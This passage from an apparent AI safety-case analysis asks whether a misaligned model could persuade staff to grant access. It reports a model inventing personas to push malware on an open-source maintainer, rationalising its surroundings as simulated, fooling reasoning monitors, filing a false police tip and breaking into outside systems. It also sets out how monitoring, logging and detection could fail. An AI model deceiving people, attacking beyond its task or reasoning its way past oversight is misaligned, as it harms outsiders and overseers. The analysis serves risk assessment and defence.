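AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it warned that some attempts had failed only narrowly, because alert people stopped them and no dependable technical safeguard would have. The new account's lack of history did count against it under one GitHub rule, which holds back automatic checks on a newcomer's proposed change until a maintainer approves them. Red Sky Alliance credits that rule with giving the reviewer a chance to catch the malware.

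An assessor should also note that the outside developer could raise the alarm because open-source projects discuss changes in public. If Model M sends a private message to one of the forty people around system R, no outsider will see it.

### Did Mythos 5 think the maintainer was real?

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. In investigations published on 23 October 2026, AISI and Anthropic both replayed the run without internet access to see how much this belief mattered.

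*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AISI's researchers edited the summary that Mythos 5 had written of its own progress shortly before submitting the malicious change. They made up to 16 edits, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three out of 25.

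The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad. It repeatedly cited a file in the project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files too. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were fake. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the model favours whatever conclusion lets it finish the task.

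Anthropic's results differ from AISI's in replays from early points in the run. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, but in only 13% after Anthropic edited its earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Such edits hardly helped once the attack was under way. The model stopped by itself in 2% of those later replays, and in 5% when the transcript made clear that the developers were real. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" explains this. That would also explain AISI's result, since its researchers made their edits when the attack was already well advanced.

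AISI's researchers also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malware to an outsider. They then looked at why the models held back in some cases.

| Model | Tried to deliver malware | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
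| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The newer Anthropic models clearly attacked less. Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, but AISI can't tell whether the models had improved or had noticed the test, as XenoSpectrum explains. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of the exercises, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. By contrast, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found more attack activity, including fake identities, in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. However, GPT-6 Astra usually wrote that the results it was getting were made up, so its 32% is hard to interpret.

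A developer can't use the low rates in an inability argument. If a model holds back because an attack would be harmful, that is evidence for a trustworthiness argument, but it doesn't show how well the model would do if it tried.

The practical barriers are more useful because some involved identity. In one simulated run, Mythos 5 gave up on contributing code because it couldn't get an email address or a GitHub account. So ordinary sign-up checks sometimes stop a capable model, though in the real incident it got past them. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that models that stop for practical reasons may attack more often where attacking is easier.

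### What one refusal shows

The July incident could easily be read as support for the sample claim, because a very capable model with internet access and almost no ethical restraint failed to persuade one volunteer to accept a change.

One failure says very little about a success rate, though. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that n of them all fail is:

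P(all n fail) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an assessor rejects any value of p that would make the observed failures less than 5% likely. After a single failure, the assessor can reject only values above 95%. Rejecting every value above 1% would take 299 failures with no successes.

The attempt was also a poor measure of how well Mythos 5 can manipulate people. Nobody was trying to draw out its full skill, and it turned to manipulation only after its other approaches had failed. By the end, its task was also unusually hard, because it had to get the maintainer to accept code after a public warning that the code was malicious.

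The incident is much more useful for disproving claims than for supporting them. A developer can no longer say that a model like Mythos 5 wouldn't think to invent a person, research its target or arrange for somebody to vouch for it. These are parts of spotting, assessing and developing, and the model did them without prompting, though that doesn't mean it did them well.

### A stranger who succeeded

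Someone using the name Jia Tan, whose identity could not be checked either, had already got much further. In autumn 2021, Jia Tan began sending in improvements to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most versions of the Linux operating system include. An unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, was maintaining the tools more or less alone.

In the spring of 2022, several other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should let someone else take over. Nobody has linked those accounts to real people, and many researchers think they were part of the same operation. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems, that XZ was an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in the future. By early 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly.

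In February 2024, a little over two years after the first contributions, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have given its makers access to a vast number of servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it about a month later because logins on a test machine took half a second too long. Most Linux users had not yet received the affected version. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, though many researchers suspect a state.

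The XZ backdoor failed in the end, but Collin had handed over control of the code more than a year before. Under the sample claim, the only test of success is whether a person grants access. The recruiter passed that test, so a checkable identity is not necessary for gaining access.

Jia Tan and Mythos 5 both seem to have used invented supporters, so that can't explain why their results were so different. The obvious difference is time, since Mythos 5 ran out of budget after 34 hours. An operator could raise that limit, but extra hours would have done little for a persona that someone had already exposed in public. The model would have had to start again under another name, which AISI says it considered.

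Jia Tan's time on the project built trust mainly because it was spent on useful work. Collin could check the patches even though he could not check who Jia Tan was. When the other accounts began to complain, he already had a helpful contributor to turn to. He was being asked to share the workload, which is much easier to agree to than a request to accept suspicious code. Mythos 5 had no such record of useful work and apparently did not try to build one.

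Jia Tan may also have been more skilled than Mythos 5. Jia Tan's malware got into official releases, while a single outside developer exposed the code from Mythos 5. But that developer found out what the code did without learning who had written it, so the failure is better evidence that the model hid its malware badly than that its personas were unconvincing.

A record of useful work was probably the most important thing Mythos 5 lacked. Two cases are too few to confirm this, especially since one of them may have involved a team. If it is true, it should not reassure developers much, because coding models are good at fixing bugs for strangers.

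The comparison also has limits in the other direction, because open-source projects depend on help from strangers and judge them by their contributions, and most companies don't. An outsider can't normally earn access to something like system R by sending in good patches. The XZ case is most useful for assessing targets who are used to accepting unpaid help from people they have never met.

### The assistant that staff already know

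Inside the company that runs system R, Model M doesn't need a cover identity, because staff know what it is and that their employer chose it. The company may also have reviewed its security, put it on everyone's computer and encouraged people to use it more. In effect, the employer has vouched for Model M, and a persona on GitHub can't get that kind of endorsement.

People can trust a machine a lot because of the role it has been given. In a Georgia Tech experiment that Paul Robinette and colleagues published in 2016, a robot guided 26 people to a room, and then the researchers set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot during the supposed emergency, although half had just watched it navigate badly. Following a robot out of a smoky building is very different from breaking a security rule, and frightened people may accept any guidance. Still,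 people trusted the robot because of its role, even when they had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier.

An AI office assistant can also use the trust employees have in other people. Its job may include passing on requests, so if it writes that the security team wants somebody's access extended, the employee will consider whether the security team would want that, and may not consider whether the assistant itself is trustworthy. A call to the security team would expose a false request, but a rule requiring that call is a safeguard and belongs in a control argument.

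The company's assistant can credibly offer help with tomorrow's report, because staff see it do that kind of work every day. But an offer of money or protection would sound as odd from the assistant as from a stranger, and perhaps odder.

Having one known identity does have a disadvantage. Mythos 5 could create another persona after somebody exposed its first, but an assistant inside a company has to keep the same name, so an employee who receives an improper request knows which system to report.

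Developers and evaluators already regard internal use as a serious concern. After the July incident, AISI warned that agents exceeding their authorised scope in "an internal research or privileged-access setting" could cause harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that for some kinds of misalignment, catastrophic harm is less likely from outside use than from use within the company. That judgement covers many kinds of harm besides manipulation, so it doesn't show how far employees would trust an assistant that asked them to break a rule.

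### The 1% claim and the name on the message

The lack of a checkable identity supports the sample claim in the outside variant, because it should make strangers less likely to answer and less likely to believe a promise of payment. It may also put off volunteers. Blake Lemoine acted on LaMDA's behalf because he knew what he was talking to, whereas a stranger who gets an email from "an AI that needs help" can't tell whether it's a hoax.

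With the invented figures, the ceiling for one person was 0.8% if a promise of payment works a fifth as well as money. If an unknown sender halves the odds on every route, the ceiling falls to 0.4%. The halving is also invented, and a developer can't get a real figure from either the July incident or XZ, although XZ does show that the odds don't fall to zero.

The inside variant has no such discount, so the ceiling stays at 0.8%. If staff's trust in the assistant raises the odds on each route by a quarter, the total reaches 1% and the claim fails.

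The claim states that Model M can exchange written messages and search the web, but it doesn't specify whose name appears on the messages or whether the model can open new accounts. Like Model M, Mythos 5 had no ready-made personas, but it used its internet access to create some. The developer should add that Model M can write only from a single account, which identifies it as an AI and names the company that runs it. That would rule out invented people in the outside variant for as long as the setting holds. It would do little in the inside variant, because the forty people already trust the account the model would have to use.

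## Patience and memory over a long relationship

Jia Tan worked on XZ Utils for about two years before releasing the backdoor. People who worry about AI manipulation often say that an AI could keep up such an effort indefinitely because it never gets bored. Sceptics reply that chatbots forget what their users told them last week. Both claims can be true of the same model, since patience, persistence and memory are different things.

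A recruiter is patient if waiting is easy for them, and persistent if they still pursue the same goal weeks later. They have memory if they can recall what the target said. An ordinary chatbot is extremely patient because it doesn't run between messages, so waiting a month for a reply takes no effort. But it may start the next conversation with no record of who the person is or what the last conversation was for.

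Waiting is also of little use unless something starts the model again. Most assistants only answer when someone writes to them, so Model M can't contact someone a week later unless its operator has given it a way to schedule messages. In the inside variant it hardly needs to schedule them, because staff write to it every day.

### A week of texting

The most direct evidence about AI and trust over more than one conversation comes from research on romance scams. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) divides these scams into three stages. In the "Hook", scammers message large numbers of people and pick out the promising ones. In the "Line", they build trust over weeks or months. In the "Sinker", they get the victim to put money into a fake investment.

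The researchers interviewed 145 insiders, many of them trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia. In one division in Myanmar, with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the Hook and the Line, largely from scripts. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to translate, polish or draft messages. None described an AI running the whole Line stage, mainly because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. Keeping an AI running through a long relationship therefore costs the manipulator money, although a company would pay for a misaligned assistant running inside it.

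To test whether an AI could do the Line stage by itself, the researchers had 22 people text two partners on WhatsApp for seven days. Participants believed both were human, but one was an AI agent built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

The model relied on software to remember the week. Every morning, the software gave it a new prompt containing its character, its aims, the day's agenda, a summary of each earlier day and the last 20 messages. This mostly worked, but the agent once forgot a participant's name and also introduced itself a second time. Participants readily accepted a simple excuse. People forget things too, so a lapse doesn't necessarily give an AI away.

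Participants trusted the AI more overall than the human partners (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would be rare if there were no real difference). The AI got 46% of them to install its app, and the human partners got 18%. The AI's lead was clearest in emotional trust and the feeling of connection. Its lead was weaker on reliability, which includes whether a partner would keep a promise, and could be due to chance (p = 0.076). This weaker result is relevant to Model M, which could only promise payment.

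Gressel and colleagues also ran three companies' content filters on 250 synthetic scam dialogues, and the filters flagged none of them as scams. This matters for a control argument that relies on such filters.

### How much the experiment proves

In a group of 22, those percentages mean that about ten people installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. Every participant dealt with both partners, so a proper test counts only the people who complied with one partner but not the other. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people complied only with the AI and nobody complied only with the human, a split that chance would produce about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both apps, the split is ten to four, and chance would produce one at least as uneven about 18% of the time. The result on trust is therefore firmer than the result on compliance.

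Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew before the end. Each had been assigned both partners, so their absence probably distorts the comparison between partners less than it distorts each partner's rate. Counting all ten as refusals would lower the AI's rate from 46% to 31%.

The human partners had only six hours of training, while real scammers have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. Participants also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, so it may have won by being more attentive rather than more skilled. The difference matters little to an assessor, because an AI could give a real target the same attention. A bigger problem is that the two partners recommended different apps, and one app may have sounded more useful than the other.

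The setting made participants easier to persuade. They had agreed to chat, and both partners introduced themselves as members of the study team. Installing an app for a researcher is also a much smaller favour than opening system R. And the participants thought they were texting a person, whereas the staff in the inside variant know that Model M is an AI.

The insiders also agreed that senior staff take over for the Sinker, because a mistake there can waste weeks of work. This shows what criminals are willing to risk, but it doesn't show that an AI would fail at the job. So neither the interviews nor the experiment includes an AI that carried a long deception through to serious harm. The study does rule out a safety argument that assumes no AI could keep someone's trust for a week.

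### Whether the target stays interested

A patient recruiter still needs a target who keeps replying. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some got a version that sought a relationship with them, and others got a colder one.

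In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Yet even as people enjoyed the AI less, they became sadder about ending their conversations, especially with the warmer versions and especially in the last week, when they were about to lose access.

Kirk and colleagues also varied whether the model could see a participant's earlier chats. This made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. So an AI doesn't need memory to be liked, at least in short chats over a month. Memory may matter much more for a recruiter, who has to keep track of what a target has already agreed to.

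Some people keep using chatbots for far longer than a month. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of the chatbot service Character.AI and tried to reach them again about a year later. Of the 439 who answered, 331 still used chatbots. Because most people didn't answer, the share of the original group still using them could be anywhere from 28% to 91%. These users had all chosen a chatbot for themselves, though, and might have lost interest in one that started asking for favours.

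### What a model can recall in late 2026

The agent in the romance-scam experiment needed daily summaries partly because a model can take in only so much text at once. Developers measure this limit, called the context window, in tokens, or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a window of one million tokens for that model, released in September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 1,050,000. By the usual rule of thumb, a million tokens is about 750,000 English words, so two people who exchanged 2,000 words a day would take just over a year to fill a window of that size.

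Context windows are therefore now large enough for a recruiter working by text to give a current model the entire message history every time it replies. This would be expensive, and the model won't always use a detail from months earlier, even when that detail is in the window.

Stored memory has also improved. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, mostly saved facts when a user asked it to. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that now builds a memory from many past chats, with the aim of keeping it useful over several years. The latest version came out in June 2026. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI measured a rise in factual recall from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and a rise in the score for staying accurate over time from 52.2% to 75.1%.

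So the system still gets about one in six factual tests wrong, and does worse when facts change. A recruiter who asks about a job the target has already left will sound careless. But a human who handles dozens of conversations makes such mistakes too, and nobody has measured how many a target will forgive.

*AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026) still calls long-term memory a "critical bottleneck" for conversational agents. Its tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, so an assessor shouldn't apply the results to the systems large companies now deploy.

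Switching off a model's memory feature may not stop it from retrieving information about a person's past. An office assistant that can search email, calendars and shared documents can look up what an employee is working on and what they complained about months ago. A developer who wants to rely on a model forgetting has to account for every record it can read, including those it can write to.

### Keeping hold of the goal

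In the romance-scam experiment, the software restated the agent's aims every morning. A misaligned model pursuing its own goal has no operator to set up such reminders, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether that model would persist.

How a goal survives depends on where it came from. If the model got the goal from training, every new session starts with it, because every copy runs on the same trained weights. If such a model lost its memory, it would lose its plan and its knowledge of the target but keep the goal. A goal that arose during one conversation will normally disappear when that conversation ends. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) examines an exception, in which a model leaves its goal in stored memory for a later session to act on.

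Researchers have mostly measured persistence using goals they gave the models. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that every agent it tested drifted from its goal to some degree. Menon, Saebo and colleagues found less drift in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). They told models to maximise profits in a simulated stock market, then sent them messages urging them to care about emissions. Over 30 steps, only the oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted noticeably.

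The newer models were less steady when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had the opposite problem: they kept pursuing the old goal after the researchers changed the official one partway through.

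Menon and colleagues write that the risk of manipulation is currently lower because agents cannot pursue goals steadily over long contexts. This claim is weak support for a safety case, because their own main experiment found almost no drift and the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, stays focused over millions of tokens and gets better results by using its own notes.

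Newer models can also run a business for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent manages a vending machine over many millions of tokens of orders, prices and negotiations. In a version with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). A simulated year takes less than a year to run, and the software kept the agent on its task throughout. Still, these results lend little support to a claim that models lose track of what they are doing after a few weeks.

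A model can also keep its goal while its manner changes. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) found that over long dialogues, seven models given characters to play sounded more and more as they did without a character. This drift should be a disadvantage for Model M in the outside variant if it has to pose as somebody else, but it makes no difference in the inside variant, where the model has no character to maintain.

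Even an assistant's usual manner can change over a long session. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, asked 23 models unrelated personal questions partway through a long coding session. Seventeen had moved noticeably away from their normal manner, often early in the session. A model that usually denies having preferences might name Python as its favourite programming language. Summarising the history to save space didn't reliably restore the normal manner, but one short reminder usually did.

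*The Assistant Axis* (2026), by contrast, found that coding conversations stayed stable and that drift was most common in talk about philosophy or therapy. It used older open models and looked at their internal activity instead of grading their answers, which may explain the difference. Neither result shows a model losing its goal. An assistant that becomes more personal over a long conversation might be easier to confide in, though neither team tested that.

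### When sessions end and models change

Long tasks and long relationships place different demands on an AI system. *Artificial Id* (2026) distinguishes an agent that works on one objective for hours or days and then stops from a system whose state persists after a task ends and influences what it does next. After Mythos 5 ran out of budget, a new session without stored notes would have had no information about the maintainer.

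A company usually runs many copies of its assistant at once. If each employee's conversations have a separate memory, the copy talking to one engineer can't use what another engineer said. This hardly limits the assistant's ability to cultivate one person, since it can draw on that person's earlier conversations whenever they return.

Model replacement limits how long the relationship can last. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company has recently retired models 12 to 14 months after release, with at least 60 days' notice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the main model in the romance-scam experiment, was available for about a year. Companies that always want the newest model switch much sooner. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November.

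A misaligned model that expects to be replaced has a reason to hurry, even if waiting has few other disadvantages, because its successor may inherit its notes but not its goal. But if the developer trains both models in similar ways, both may have the same flaw, and the successor would then have the goal as well as the notes.

Human organisations routinely change the person who runs a relationship. Soviet intelligence recruited Kim Philby in 1934, and several officers ran him in turn. Moscow recalled one of them and had him shot, but Philby kept spying for the Soviets. Of the 145 scam-compound insiders, 127 described systematic handovers, so victims often confide in one persona while different people type. A change of model can be more obvious, as the protests over GPT-4o showed, but an office assistant with the same name and notes may keep an employee's trust when its model changes.

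Long espionage careers are weak evidence that recruiters need years to win an agent over, because the length of a career often reflects how long the agent remained useful. Philby agreed to help within months of meeting his recruiter. The long wait was for access, since he didn't join MI6 until 1940. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, needed no cultivation. He walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 and spied for Moscow for almost nine years.

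The act in the sample claim happens once, and the forty people already have access. Some of them might need the year of development that Mulligan describes, but Korbein Schultz needed about four weeks. Limiting a model's life to twelve months would rule out a Philby-style operation but leave plenty of time for a case like Schultz's.

### The 1% claim over six months

Patience and memory mainly affect the cultivation route, which makes up only 0.1 of the 0.8 percentage points in the inside variant. If the developer could prove that Model M forgets everything overnight, and that a recruiter who forgets can't cultivate anyone, the ceiling would fall to 0.7%.

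The opposite error would matter more. If months of daily help that the model remembers double both the chance that someone agrees and the chance that they go through with it (the doubling is invented too), the figure for cultivation rises from 0.1% to 0.4% and the ceiling rises to 1.1%, so the claim fails. In the outside variant, where an unknown sender halves the figure for every route, the same change would raise the ceiling only from 0.4% to 0.55%. The model would also have to keep a stranger interested for months, and each extra message would give that stranger another chance to report it.

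Long acquaintance may also lead more people to volunteer, because attachment grows with use. In the inside variant, a rise in volunteering from 0.5% to 0.7% would be enough to reach the limit without any deliberate cultivation.

In the sample claim, Model M can keep notes, so the developer can't argue that it has no memory. The developer should also state in the claim whether the model can start conversations, which company records it can search, whether its copies share notes and whether a later version will inherit them. If the last point is left out, version 2 could take over a relationship that the safety case for version 1 didn't cover.

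The claim's end date also matters, because a relationship that begins in March may not lead to a request until August, which a claim that expires on 30 June won't cover. When the developer renews the claim for the second half of the year, it can't simply reuse the old probabilities, because the forty people will by then have worked with the model for six months.

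## Logs and the chance of being caught

A company can log everything Model M writes to the forty people around system R, whereas a human spy can talk to someone in a park without leaving a record. Logging makes it more likely that somebody will step in before the model's persuasion leads to harm, but it doesn't make the model less persuasive, as having no face and no money does. Dassanayake and colleagues therefore put detection under control arguments, together with limits on how the model can present information to staff and measures that make staff harder to manipulate.

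Putting it in the wrong place leads to a wrong number, because the two arguments multiply:

P(harm, if the model tries) = P(success with no safeguards) × P(safeguards fail to stop it)

Suppose the model would succeed with probability 0.8% without any safeguards, and that monitoring would stop three out of four of those successes (an invented share). The risk is then 0.2%. If a developer lowers 0.8% to 0.2% in the inability argument "because we log everything", then takes credit for the same monitoring again in the control argument, they get 0.05%, a quarter of the correct figure.

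### Can monitoring make a long campaign impossible?

There is a reasonable reply. Winning somebody over takes time, and every exchange is another chance for a reviewer to notice. If reviewers have a probability d of noticing on any one day, and the days are independent, the probability that the model gets through n days unnoticed is:

P(unnoticed for n days) = (1 − d)ⁿ

If d is 2%, a figure invented for illustration, the model has a 98% chance of getting through one day without being caught, a 57% chance of getting through four weeks, and a less than 3% chance of getting through 180 days. However persuasive it is, such a model is very unlikely to complete a six-month plan.

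This works if reviewers read the logs during the campaign, stop it once they notice it, and make independent misses. The last condition is the hardest to meet. A reviewer who passes over Monday's messages because they look friendly will probably pass over Tuesday's for the same reason, so half a year of review may be little better than a day. Repeated review also helps little when recruitment is fast, because a person who volunteers, or who does one task for a promised fee, may need only a conversation or two.

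Even where all the conditions hold, the plan is hopeless only because of the reviewers. If the company cuts their budget, the model can still do everything it could do before. If a model doesn't try because it expects to get caught, its restraint also depends on the reviewers, and it might choose differently once it learned that nobody was checking. So the reply is a good control argument, and a developer should present it as one.

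### What a spy leaves behind

Human recruiters also get caught. Mulligan describes surveillance as a main difficulty of a case officer's work. If a security service sees an officer meeting an agent, the officer is expelled at best, and the agent goes to prison or worse. Following a well-trained officer used to take several teams of people, so only the most capable services did it regularly. Cameras and AI are now making it much cheaper. A service can also search recordings for patterns in an officer's movements long after a meeting. Colleagues can betray officers too. Harold Nicholson, who taught at the CIA, sold the names of its trainees to Moscow.

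But most of this surveillance captures where people went. If two people talk in person, out of range of any microphone, there is no record of what they said. Mulligan writes that an officer can't meet an agent where a camera will record the meeting. By that standard, a hosted model, one that runs on a company's servers, never has a private conversation. Its log can contain both sides of every exchange and often the model's written reasoning, while nobody has a comparable record of a human recruiter's thoughts.

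Mulligan also points out that a security service can't investigate every innocent-looking act in a city, but it can investigate every such act by a known intelligence officer. Similarly, a company worried about Model M already knows which system to monitor.

A model also can't erase what is in the log. In July 2026 Mythos 5 rewrote the public history of its malicious code, but AISI could still see this by reviewing the run. In principle, then, an AI is far more exposed to detection than a spy. How much protection this gives depends on whether someone holds the log, reads it in time and recognises what it shows.

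### Who holds the log, and who reads it

In the inside variant of the sample claim, the company that owns system R can keep the log, or at least ask its supplier for it. In the outside variant, the log belongs to whoever operates the model. The target's employer sees only the messages that arrive on its own systems, not the model's reasoning or its messages to anyone else.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and whoever runs it decides whether to keep logs. The developer therefore can't count on reading the model's conversations, although this wouldn't affect an inability argument for the same model.

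Keeping logs is also easier than reviewing them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse unrelated to manipulation. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's safety filters did not run on the platforms through which about 50,000 outside workers gave feedback on its models. A setting that turned off blocking also turned off the record of suspicious exchanges. The raw transcripts still existed, but nothing flagged which of the 133 million exchanges a reviewer should open.

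### How long detection took

The July incident shows both the strength and the weakness of a full record. According to AISI, the unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, its security team's general monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert.

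Once somebody looked, the response was very fast. But AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and it acknowledges that such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Network traffic also set off the alert, not the messages Mythos 5 had been writing to real people under false names. An assistant that only chatted with colleagues would have produced no strange traffic for a security team to find.

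Anthropic's own search of its records took much longer. In July 2026 it scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into real outside systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

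Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This result is reassuring about break-ins, but the episode also shows that a company can hold the evidence for seven months without knowing it, and that a first search by capable people can miss some of it.

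All four incidents were intrusions into computer systems, not attempts to win anyone over. A smaller case comes closer because it involved a false message to people. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached the Philadelphia police's page for unsolved murders. It filled in the form, claiming to have seen somebody who matched the description. Its instructions prohibited actions such as logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

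| Case | Happened | Discovered | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests | From 25 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | 3 days |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |

Korbein Schultz went from his first payment to sending restricted documents in about four weeks. A three-day delay would have left time to stop a recruiter who worked at that speed, but the other two delays would not. Three cases are too few to give a reliable average, and they include only incidents that somebody eventually found. The delays may also be shorter now, because Anthropic has since introduced more thorough monitoring, including live monitors that can block an action. It found that these reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, though that result is also about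 hacking.

### Why friendly messages are hard to judge

Anthropic could cut 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, or about 2%, because a break-in over the internet leaves clear traces that a computer can search for, such as a web address. Manipulation leaves no equivalent trace. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Friendly remarks from an office assistant are even harder to classify, since being friendly is part of its job.

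Dassanayake and colleagues imagine a model deployed for safety research that first earns credit by being helpful, then presents its requests for wider access as a way to speed up the research. Suppose Model M asks an engineer about her workload in March, offers to take over a dull task in April, and suggests in May that it could do the task faster with access to system R. An honest assistant might write the same three messages. They would be manipulative only because of the aim behind them, which a reviewer can't detect from the March message alone and can't be sure of even after reading all three.

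Checking messages one at a time also produces many false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the forty people exchanges twenty messages with the model on each of 125 working days, for a total of 100,000 messages. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them raises 1,000 false alarms, or eight every working day. At that rate, reviewers may soon stop taking alarms seriously.

With such a small target pool, a company could instead have the monitor read all forty relationships in full, each with 2,500 messages. At forty words a message, each comes to 100,000 words, which fits easily in the context window of a current model. The monitor could then detect how the requests had changed since March. This seems much more promising than judging single messages, though the company would have to measure how well it works, and staff may object to a machine reading everything they have told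 their assistant. Existing filters are a poor substitute, since the ones Gressel and colleagues tried missed all 250 of their scam dialogues.

### When the log gives the purpose away

Reviewers' work is far easier when someone has written down the purpose of the friendly messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose accounts the company had banned. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to make some fake material, but NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that they mostly used it to write reports to their superiors.

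Those reports gave OpenAI the operators' own account of how they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed that one such event took place, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to a report about it. The operators also described running a fake think tank in Latin America. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut had "helped get them caught". OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) mentions an earlier network that had ChatGPT polish its work reports, which revealed the network's own security concerns.

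A log reliably shows what somebody typed, but it is much weaker evidence of what they did. In their reports, the Russian operators took credit for some events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI had to check their claims against what had happened outside the chat.

We shouldn't expect the same luck with a misaligned model, because the operators had bosses to impress and a model pursuing its own goal has no one to report to. It might still reveal its plan in its reasoning or in the notes it keeps for later sessions. A model with no memory between sessions has to write its plan down somewhere, and reviewers can read those notes too.

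A model's reasoning can mislead a reader, though. In one incident that Anthropic found in its own records, separate from the one at AISI, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They caught the other incidents but would have missed this one, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and they treated this as true.

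Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was trying to evade oversight. It was apparently giving itself reasons to continue, and those reasons also convinced the monitor. A persuasive model might do this more often, which is a reason to test monitors on manipulation specifically. In follow-up questioning, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer, so what a model writes may depend on its expected audience.

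### The person on the other end

The forty people may also notice that something is wrong. In the July incident, a maintainer and a suspicious member of the public stopped the malicious code, and AISI's own monitoring detected it only afterwards. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp, although the scammers had been using ChatGPT to write and translate their messages. By then the Cambodia-based network may have dealt with hundreds of targets.

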